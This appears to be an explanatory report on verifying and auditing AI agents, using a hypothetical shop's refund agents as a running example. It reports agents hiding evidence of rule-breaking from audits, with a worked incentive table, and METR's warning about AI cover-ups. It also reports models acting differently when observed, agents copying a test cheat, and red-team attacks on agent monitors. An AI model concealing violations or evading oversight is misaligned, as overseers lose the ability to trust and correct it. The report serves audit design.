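Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether pairs of reviewers from different companies find more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The experiment had 900 review sessions under ten conditions. In the main comparison, reviewers saw only the finished work:

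| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The 14-point gain is statistically significant. But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two, so the pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a 4-point difference that is not significant. This comparison excludes one piece of work because a session failed.

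Claude and GPT-5.4 still shared many misses. Both found 35 of the 150 errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 errors between them instead of 85. These counts imply a correlation (φ) of about 0.31 between their misses, which makes the pair worth about one and a half independent votes. Adding a Gemini reviewer raised the detection rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

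Song also raises serious doubts about the records. The 360 same-model sessions have no raw model output, because another Claude session transcribed the results into files. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run, which was not part of the main comparison, and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified.

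The scoring also has problems. The program that matched findings to planted errors could give credit for the right line number alone, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It also compared the reviewers' words with Korean descriptions of the errors, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Claude may have lost some credit as a result, and the benefit of the second model may have been exaggerated. In a check on another benchmark's published data, a mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than a same-model pair, a difference that could be due to chance.

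Different models have caught one another's mistakes elsewhere. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs, a Gemini verifier approved three supposed solutions to an open problem, and a GPT verifier rejected them. Requiring both verifiers to approve a solution blocked all three. But the GPT verifier approved nothing in any of the 12 cases, so it would have blocked them on its own. A mixed pair is still useful because a company may not know in advance which verifier is weaker.

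*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides stronger support for mixing models. On questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, agreement between different models always identified a correct answer when one was available. Having one model score its own candidate answers gave almost no benefit on any of the benchmarks. Competition answers are numbers, so two models that make different mistakes will rarely reach the same wrong number. Two verifiers that can only approve or reject a refund will agree whenever both are wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

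### New evidence or a new model

Changing the judge model does not help if the evidence does not show whether the agent succeeded. All five of Advani's judge models struggled to spot false success from transcripts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives one reason: in a customer-service benchmark, a successful conversation and a failed one can end with the same polite message.

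Different kinds of records can answer different questions. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) compares them for a simulated shopping agent. The final cart shows whether the agent chose the right products. Checking what the agent told the customer about a product requires the product catalogue and the rest of the shop's state. Judging whether each tool call suited the request also requires a record of what the customer had revealed by that point.

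A model may find its own mistake when it is given new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives two more reasons why a second look by the same model can help. The reviewer can concentrate on one claim, and it can compare several attempts at the task and investigate where they disagree. An error that appears in every attempt may still go unexamined.

The medical image study used such a focused check. A model looked for one visual difference between its original answer and a rival answer, without seeing either answer. The check caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had earlier accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones.

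A clean comparison of new evidence with a new model would vary both separately. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, come closest, in a study of agents that operate desktops, phones and websites. Some verifiers saw only the agent's screenshots, while others could also have a second model inspect the live system. The table shows how often each verifier agreed with an executable test of the outcome:

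| Verifier | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, screenshots only (best of three methods) | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Same small model, with live checks | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with live checks | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Small model trained to choose live checks | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Live checks helped the small model in all three settings, though by only half a point on phones. Replacing the small model with GPT-5.4 raised agreement on desktops but lowered it on phones and the web. On average, adding live checks helped more than switching to the larger model. The comparison is imperfect because the screenshot-only methods used different prompts. It also doesn't measure how much the verifiers' errors overlap, because one verifier replaces the other.

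Access to evidence was not enough by itself. Another method with live checks averaged 64.0%, slightly below the best screenshot-only method. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained model looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

A reviewer can also misread new evidence. In a test by Pavlíček and colleagues, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the evidence packet contained only passages about other subjects. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The small Qwen auditor accepted this passage as proof that the claim was false, and the quotation-checking program passed it because the quotation was genuine. The larger Qwen auditor rejected the passage as proof.

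These results suggest that the shop's first extra check should read the payment ledger or the current policy directly, even if it uses the same model as the agents. A different model is more useful when no record can settle the question, such as whether an unusual complaint falls under the policy. That model should be at least as capable as the existing reviewer. In Song's experiment, the weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

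The shop can also measure the overlap by running both checkers on the same refunds and comparing their errors. In Kohli's tests, the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 items, but the judges were wrong on roughly a third of those items. If 40 refunds in 1,000 are wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 8 wrong ones, and each checker might miss 2. To find out whether its checkers miss the same cases, the shop would need to collect known errors from past refunds or plant new ones.

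## When a checking layer is worth its cost

Whether agents need an independent check before launch depends on how often they make mistakes, how well the check works, and how much a mistake costs. A company can estimate all three from test cases, then compare the losses the check would prevent with the cost of running it.

### One thousand cases

Suppose the agents get 10% of cases wrong, and the check has a detection rate of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Those rates are close to what Luo and colleagues found when command-line agents tested their own first solutions. For 1,000 cases:

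| | Wrong (100) | Correct (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags | 61 caught | 90 false alarms |
| Check passes | 39 missed | 810 passed |

The check lowers the error rate among the cases it passes to 4.6% (39 of 849). Someone also has to review the 151 flagged cases, 90 of which were correct.

A second check with the same rates would leave all 39 errors if it misses the same ones as the first check, and about 15 if its misses are unrelated. Even then, it would be less worthwhile than the first check, because it would catch 24 more errors but raise 81 more false alarms. That is more than three false alarms for each error caught, compared with one and a half for the first check.

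### The break-even rule

Let p be the agents' error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Each check costs c, each review of a flagged case costs r, and each error that gets through costs L. Assume for now that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. The check then prevents an average loss of p·d·L per case. It costs c, plus r for each flag, whether the flag is correct (p·d of cases) or false ((1 − p)·f of cases). It pays when

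p·d·L > c + p·d·r + (1 − p)·f·r

or, after moving the reviews of real errors to the left,

p·d·(L − r) > c + (1 − p)·f·r

With c = $0.10 and r = $5, the right-hand side is $0.55 and p·d is 0.061, so an error must cost more than 5 + 0.55/0.061, or about $14. Of that $14, about $7.40 pays for reviewing false alarms, $5 for reviewing the real error and $1.60 for running the check. Making the check cheaper would therefore save little, while reducing its false alarms would save a lot. The break-even loss also rises steeply as the agents improve:

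| Agents' error rate | Break-even loss, 10% false alarms | Break-even loss, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14 | $7 |
| 1% | $103 | $30 |
| 0.1% | $988 | $251 |

If a wrong refund costs the online shop $60 and its agents err 1% of the time, this check isn't worth having unless the shop can cut the false alarms.

The same rule applies to the second check, which starts from an error rate of 4.6%. If its misses are unrelated to the first check's, it is worth its cost when an error costs more than about $26. If it misses the same errors as the first check, it is never worth its cost because it catches nothing new.

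The rule uses an average loss, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose most of the shop's errors cost $10, but one in 10,000 exposes the customer database and costs $2 million. The true average is $210, well above the break-even point. But a trial with 100 errors would almost certainly include only the $10 kind, and the shop would conclude that it didn't need the check. Even the correct average is a poor guide if a single loss could bankrupt the company.

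Irreversible acts need similar care. A false alarm usually causes a delay, whereas nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup. Harm to third parties is also easy to leave out. If an agent reveals a customer's address, most of the harm falls on the customer, so a company that counts only its own costs will set L too low. In some fields, the law requires a check regardless of the result of the calculation.

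### Setting a threshold during a run

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, so the company has to choose the score at which to step in. If the score is a well-calibrated probability of error, q, finished work is worth reviewing when q·L is greater than r, where L is the cost of an error and r is the cost of a review. If an error costs $60 and a review costs $5, the shop should review any refund with more than about an 8% chance of being wrong.

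Deciding when to stop a run in progress is harder, because each step gives the verifier another chance to stop a good run. A verifier that wrongly flags 5% of good runs at each of ten steps will flag about 40% of them at least once if the mistakes are independent.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, present a method that sets one threshold for the whole run. It works with any verifier that scores each step, and it needs past runs with known outcomes:

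1. **Estimate the chance of success.** After each step, a simple classifier uses the scores so far to estimate the probability g that the run will succeed.
2. **Turn it into a ratio.** The method computes M = (1 − g)/g × s/(1 − s), where s is the share of past runs that succeeded. M estimates how many times more likely these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. If 80% of past runs succeeded and g is now 50%, M is 1 × 4 = 4.
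3. **Set the threshold.** For a separate set of successful runs, the method records the highest M that each run reached, and places the threshold near the top of these values. Using the highest value from each run allows for the repeated checks.
4. **Flag the run.** In live use, the method flags a run as soon as M exceeds the threshold.

The company chooses two numbers, α and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the method will flag at most a fraction α of successful runs, however many steps they take. Allowing for an unlucky choice of past runs, the overall false-alarm rate is at most α + δ. To keep that rate below 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues would set α to 9% and δ to 1%. Setting the threshold then requires at least 49 successful runs (ln(0.01)/ln(0.91), rounded up). With fewer, the method never flags anything.

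The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors, so even a method that never flags anything satisfies it. A company that worries more about misses can limit the miss rate instead by swapping the roles of successful and failed runs, but it then has no guarantee about false alarms. Both guarantees assume that live runs resemble past runs, so the shop would need to collect new runs after changing its model or its returns policy.

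Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and question answering with 2025-era models, including Claude Sonnet 4. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores with a fixed cut-off | 84% | 60% |
| Raw scores with a threshold set as in step 3 | 36% | 12% |
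| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The method can also save money by stopping failing runs early, but it stops some that would have succeeded too. On a set of mathematics problems, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while generating 84% as much text. Skipping one problem in seven at random would do almost as well. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the text.

### How much people can review

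The break-even rule assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and always cost the same. If they correct only half of the flagged errors, the break-even loss in the example doubles to $28. A review also costs more when there is a queue, because it delays the other cases. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the risk needed to justify a review rises with congestion and falls as the errors that get through cause larger losses. A busy team should therefore skip review for some cases that it would check on a quiet day.

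Too many reviews may also make each one less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of reviews and then gets steadily worse from fatigue. Sending all 125 proposed actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan assumed this decline instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows that extra review can backfire but not how often it does.

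Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. But in a test by Anthropic, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to the website Hyrax. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

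Anthropic has since made the automated check the default on most plans. The company was testing its own product, and a fair comparison also has to count the safe commands each side blocked. Still, 5% is a very low detection rate for a control that many companies treat as their final safeguard.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, though this may be partly because plans need changing more often than single commands do. Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving each step. According to a summary of Anthropic's usage data by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, about 20% of new users' sessions use full automatic approval, compared with over 40% of experienced users' sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

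### Deference to the machine

Even reviewers who are not tired can show automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. The size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Although the researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They were highly confident in 79% of the solutions where they missed it.

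Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

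*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested two common remedies in a much larger experiment. Its 2,784 participants saw tables of company emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and judged whether the figure was right. Some had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the others did, but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

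Whether participants caught an error depended more on the kind of error than on either remedy. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the emissions reporting rules to spot. A reviewer at the shop may therefore notice a $600 refund for a $60 lamp but approve a refund that violates the returns policy.

Expertise and training do not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.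 The trial had no group without AI advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Experts do not always defer to AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in another 29. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so wrong advice misled them in more than 7% of the cases where they received it. Making their own estimate first may also have made them less likely to defer.

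A warning tied to the individual case may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the uncertainty range is 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, and the traffic light would mislead doctors whenever the other models made the same mistake.

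A company should therefore test its reviewers as it would any other verifier. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing and effectiveness must be evaluated directly. The simplest way is to add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. That framework also sets a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company slows the agents down, pauses low-priority work or adds staff.

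These measures are sensible, but few people have studied them in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that most earlier research on oversight was either conceptual or used artificial tasks.

### From shadow running to limited authority

A company can't test everything before launch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing of long runs costs more than most companies can afford. Engineers at a conference covered by InfoQ (2026) said that single-message tests miss failures that appear only later in a conversation. A staged launch lets the company collect evidence from real cases while limiting the damage from failures.

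The shop could begin with a shadow run, in which the agents process real complaints but the harness only records their decisions, and staff handle the complaints as before. Comparing the agents' decisions with the staff's gives an estimate of p. To estimate d, staff must also examine a sample of the refunds that the check passed, because these include the errors it missed. In the worked example, about 9 of every 200 refunds that the check passed would be wrong.

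A clean record in a short trial is weak evidence. If the agents made no errors in 300 refunds, their true error rate could still be about 1%, since agents with that rate have a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. A shadow run also cannot show how customers would have responded to the agents' messages, because the customers received the staff's replies instead.

In the next stage, the agents propose refunds and a person approves each one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that works this way, with an agent recommending fixes and engineers carrying them out. The shop could mistake a high approval rate for high accuracy at this stage, because staff may be clicking "approve" without checking. Planting some incorrect proposals would show whether staff catch them.

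The shop can then give the agents limited authority. If a wrong refund costs only the amount paid, the worked example suggests letting them pay refunds under about $14 without a further check. A daily cap would limit the total loss if the same mistake recurred. A person would still decide on larger refunds and anything irreversible. That person also needs the authority to stop the agents, withdraw their access to the payment tool and reverse recent payments. The shop can raise the limit as evidence builds up, and should lower it after the model or policy changes.

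Pan and colleagues found several other versions of this approach. Some teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were close at hand. One team gave its agent read-only access, so it could write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. Others sent low-confidence outputs to experts and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. That sample matters because agents are often confidently wrong. Pan and colleagues described what teams do, but did not compare staged launches with immediate ones.

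### What production teams do

The same study is among the best sources on current practice. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or in pilots with real users. Not everyone answered every question. Among those who did:

- 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five.
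- 74% used people to check outputs, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal set of test cases and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring. Every team that used an LLM judge also used human review. One practical reason for relying on people was that errors could take time to surface. For example, the errors of one AI agent used in insurance came to light only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

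Most teams in the study considered some outside check necessary, but the results don't show whether their checks worked. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they studied systems that had reached users, which leaves out failed projects. Agents now work much longer without help than they did in 2025, so teams have probably loosened the limits on steps.

Few companies have published figures on what their checks achieve. Isotopes AI, which sells a system for financial analysis, is one of them. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. A planning agent sets the criteria for success, the user approves the plan, and other agents write and run the code. Critics, which run on models from other providers, can reject the code, the charts or the final output and send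 the work back to be redone.

In one session, the system had to match nine invoices with a company's recorded expenses. The code critic rejected the program for failing to extract invoice numbers from one supplier's files, dates from another's and totals from a third's. Without those rejections, the program would have run normally and produced a plausible but unreliable match.

Over 522 production sessions, the results were:

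| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed the critics at the first attempt | 130 (24.9%) |
| Recovered after a code or chart critic rejected the work | 344 (65.9%) |
| Recovered after the output critic rejected the work | 7 (1.3%) |
| Rejected by the user | 41 (7.9%) |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that the critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%, but neither figure is a true error rate. The 75% is the share of sessions that did not pass on the first attempt, and nobody measured how many of the critics' rejections were false alarms. The 7.9% counts only the sessions that users rejected, and users miss errors too. Without a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, we can't use the break-even rule to tell whether the critics were worth their cost.

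In the 392 sessions that needed more than one attempt, repeat attempts used 38.6% of the credits charged to customers and 21.8% of the processing time. They added 63% to the credits spent on first attempts. This leaves out the critics' work on those first attempts, so the full cost of checking was higher. Just 109 sessions, each with at least six extra attempts, used 68% of the repeat credits, so limiting retries could save a lot of money.

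The company also compared the system with a single agent on one reconciliation task. The single agent was right in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20, but the full system took two to four times as long. With so few trials, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. When asked to verify its work, the single agent replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 3 of 5 trials.

The same data are evidence against adding more layers. The code and chart critics together recovered 344 sessions, and the output critic that followed them recovered 7. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues calculate that another critic as effective as the output critic would recover about 6 more. They attribute most of the remaining rejections to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual accounting cases, where the critics lacked the information to judge. Another critic with the same information would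 have the same problem, so asking the user is likely to help more. The system did this in 30 sessions, pausing to request a missing document or detail.

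## How the system and its checks are audited

Isotopes AI published no detection rate for its critics. To calculate one, an audit would have to review the sessions the critics passed and count the errors they missed.

The auditor can be an employee. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. If a product team examines its own system, he prefers to call that an evaluation. At the online shop, the finance department could audit the refund agents, provided it did not build them and does not report to the people who did.

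### What the record must hold

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp writes again three months later to say that the money never arrived. If the shop asked the agent what happened, its explanation would be newly generated, because a model retains nothing of an old run beyond what the harness gives it. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that such explanations are worth very little in a dispute, where people first want to know who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened.

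More logging may not help if it captures the wrong things. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes reviews in which every log worked but nobody could establish what the model had seen, why it had chosen a tool or whose authority it had used. For the lamp, a record that answers such questions would contain the following:

| What the shop keeps | What an auditor can find out |
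|---|---|
| The customer's message and the order data as they stood that day | What the agents had to decide |
| The full text the model received at each step | Whether it saw this year's returns policy or last year's |
| The model version, instructions, tool definitions and rule settings | Which system made the decision, and whether the amount rule was on |
| The login the agent used, its limits and who granted it | Whether the agent had authority to pay $60 |
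| Every tool call and reply, with the time | Whether it requested one payment, two or none |
| Every verifier's verdict, pass or fail | Which checks ran before the payment |
| Any human decision, with what the person saw | Whether the approver saw the policy or only the amount |
| The ledger entry, read after the payment | Whether the money left the shop |

The hardest thing to establish is why the agent acted as it did. Its written reasoning may help, but it can leave out what caused the choice. An auditor who has the full input can test an explanation by changing the suspected cause and rerunning the step. If the agent refunds too much in 18 of 20 reruns with last year's policy and in none with this year's, the old policy was very probably the cause. The test works only while the same version of the model is available.

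Darinor recommends collecting the record in the harness, which assembles the model's input and handles each tool call before it runs. A company that relies on the model provider's copy may find it gone. OpenAI's published policy is to keep API data for 30 days by default, and under some contracts it keeps none, so the record would no longer exist by the time of the lamp complaint. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The shop's logs contain customers' names and addresses, so it also needs to limit who can read them.

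### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence of a mistake, even by accident, for instance while clearing disk space. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

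The harness should therefore write the log under an account that the agents cannot use, to storage that accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. It can also link the entries with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry e depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone later changes the twelfth log entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the fingerprints, so the shop should send the latest one to another department every day.

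The chain reveals later changes to the log, but the entries may have been incomplete or false from the start. An auditor can check for this by comparing the log with a record that the agents do not control, such as the shop's bank statement. If the statement shows a payment with no matching tool call, money left by a route the harness doesn't cover. A tool call with no matching payment suggests that the payment was never made, as the customer with the lamp claims.

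Monitoring systems need testing by people who try to get around them. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one of its employees worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Since outsiders found vulnerabilities in these systems, a company should not assume that its own monitoring has none.

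### Measuring what a verifier misses

To find the errors a verifier missed, auditors have to check a random sample of the cases it passed, as in a shadow run. False alarms are easier to count because someone reviews the cases the verifier flags.

Suppose the agents issued 10,000 refunds last quarter. The verifier flagged 600 of them, and reviewers confirmed that 300 were wrong. The auditor then examined 400 of the 9,400 refunds that the verifier passed and found that 4, or 1%, were wrong. If that rate holds for all 9,400, the verifier missed about 94 errors, and its detection rate was about 300/394, or 76%.

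The estimate is rough because it depends on only four errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among the passed refunds runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, so the verifier may have missed between about 25 and 240 errors. Its detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 92%.

Reviewers of the sample should work out each refund from the order, the policy and the ledger without knowing what the verifier decided, since an earlier verdict can sway them. Mixing in some flagged refunds also stops them from assuming that every case is fine.

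A sample with no errors sets an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of the passed refunds is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean cases, as in the shadow run, the bound is about 1%. At $5 a review, the cost from the earlier break-even example, stronger statements soon become expensive:

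| Clean random cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $150 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $150,000 |

The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half and find none in 300 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 2%, not 1%. If they notice every error and find one, the bound is about 1.6%. If they find none but only 15 of the 300 cases were refunds in store credit, the bound for those refunds is about 18%.

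A clean sample is also weak evidence that the verifier works well when the agents rarely make mistakes. Suppose that in another quarter the verifier caught only 20 wrong refunds out of 10,000, and a sample of 300 passed refunds contained no errors. Up to about 100 wrong refunds could still have got through, so the verifier's detection rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 100%.

Auditors can measure the verifier's miss rate more directly by planting known errors. The auditor could take 60 correct refunds, change each so that it breaks the returns policy, and send them through the verifier on a copy of the system that cannot pay out money. If the verifier catches all 60, its miss rate for that kind of error is probably below 5%. Running the 60 originals as well gives the false-alarm rate.

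This result holds only for the kinds of error the auditor planted, and planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones. Using mistakes from the shop's own history helps with both problems. The auditor should also report results for each kind of error separately, because a verifier that catches every wrong amount but no wrong customers would still have a respectable average detection rate.

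If the audit tests the agents themselves, the planted complaints need to look like ordinary ones. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes August 2026 research by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to work for AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed.

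Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced by random sampling because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling live refunds is still useful because it shows how the agents behave with real customers, but the shop can also plant cases to try out a fraud that nobody has attempted yet.

These figures apply only to one version of the system. If the shop changes the model behind the agents or the verifier, the agents will make different mistakes or the verifier will miss different ones. The 300 clean cases from before the change become weak evidence, and the count should start again. The shop can rerun the planted errors automatically before each change goes live, and the auditor can take a larger sample of real refunds in the following weeks. The shop should do the same when it changes the returns policy or the agents' instructions.

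### When audits encourage concealment

So far the agents have made honest mistakes, but an agent that breaks a rule to complete its task may also try to hide what it did. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analysed this problem in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in October 2026. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes their model, in which a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. More frequent audits deter some violations but give the agents that still break the rules more reason to hide it.

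A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One agent can earn 4 extra points of reward by breaking a rule, and another can earn 10. An agent loses 50 points if an audit finds the evidence. It can try to hide the evidence, which makes it lose 3 points and works four times out of five. An agent that obeys the rule neither gains nor loses points.

| Expected reward | Audits of 5% of runs | Audits of 25% of runs |
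|---|---|---|
| 4-point agent breaks the rule openly | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| 4-point agent breaks it and hides the evidence | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 10-point agent breaks the rule openly | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 10-point agent breaks it and hides the evidence | 6.5 | 4.5 |

If auditors inspect 5% of runs, both agents do best by breaking the rule openly. Raising the rate to 25% makes the first agent obey, but the second then does best by breaking the rule and hiding the evidence. Audits detect only 20% of hidden violations, so the auditors still catch just 5% of the second agent's violations (25% × 20%). A company that counted only the violations it caught would see the total fall and might conclude that the problem had nearly gone.

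If the agents could not hide the evidence, auditing 25% of runs would deter both. Auditing only 5% would also deter them if the penalty rose from 50 points to 250. But if hiding still worked, that larger penalty would not deter the second agent. Gans and Holden similarly find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives attempts at concealment, the agent does not know in advance which runs the auditors will choose, and the penalty is large enough. If an agent can easily erase all the evidence, a larger penalty alone cannot guarantee detection.

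They also consider a task that no agent can complete within the rules. If the agent gets credit only for finishing, it may do better by trying something forbidden than by stopping. Giving credit for recognising that the task is impossible gives it a reason to stop. Vaid's agents faced a similar situation with their faulty test, although their instructions told them to stop and explain.

The paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure deployed agents, which may not weigh rewards and penalties as the model assumes. Vaid's experiments offer a little support for deterrence, since fewer agents copied a cheat after reading that an audit had penalised it, but they did not test whether audits lead to concealment. A shop that buys a finished model cannot set its training rewards, but it can protect the log, keep secret which cases are audited, and give the agents fewer tools to misuse.

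Overloaded reviewers can also weaken deterrence. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to find violations by companies. They conclude that partial investment in monitoring may produce a review queue but little deterrence.

### Outside auditors at AI developers

The shop can audit its own harness and records, but it can't see how another company trained the model its agents use. Outside auditors of AI developers try to fill this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their work as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up against deception. It concludes that even the best current assessments lack features that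 are standard in more established industries, such as independent auditors' extensive use of non-public information.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR published its approach to such assessments on 14 October 2026. A company may redact confidential information from a report, but METR keeps the right to disclose the redaction and whether any important finding depended on the missing information.

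The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

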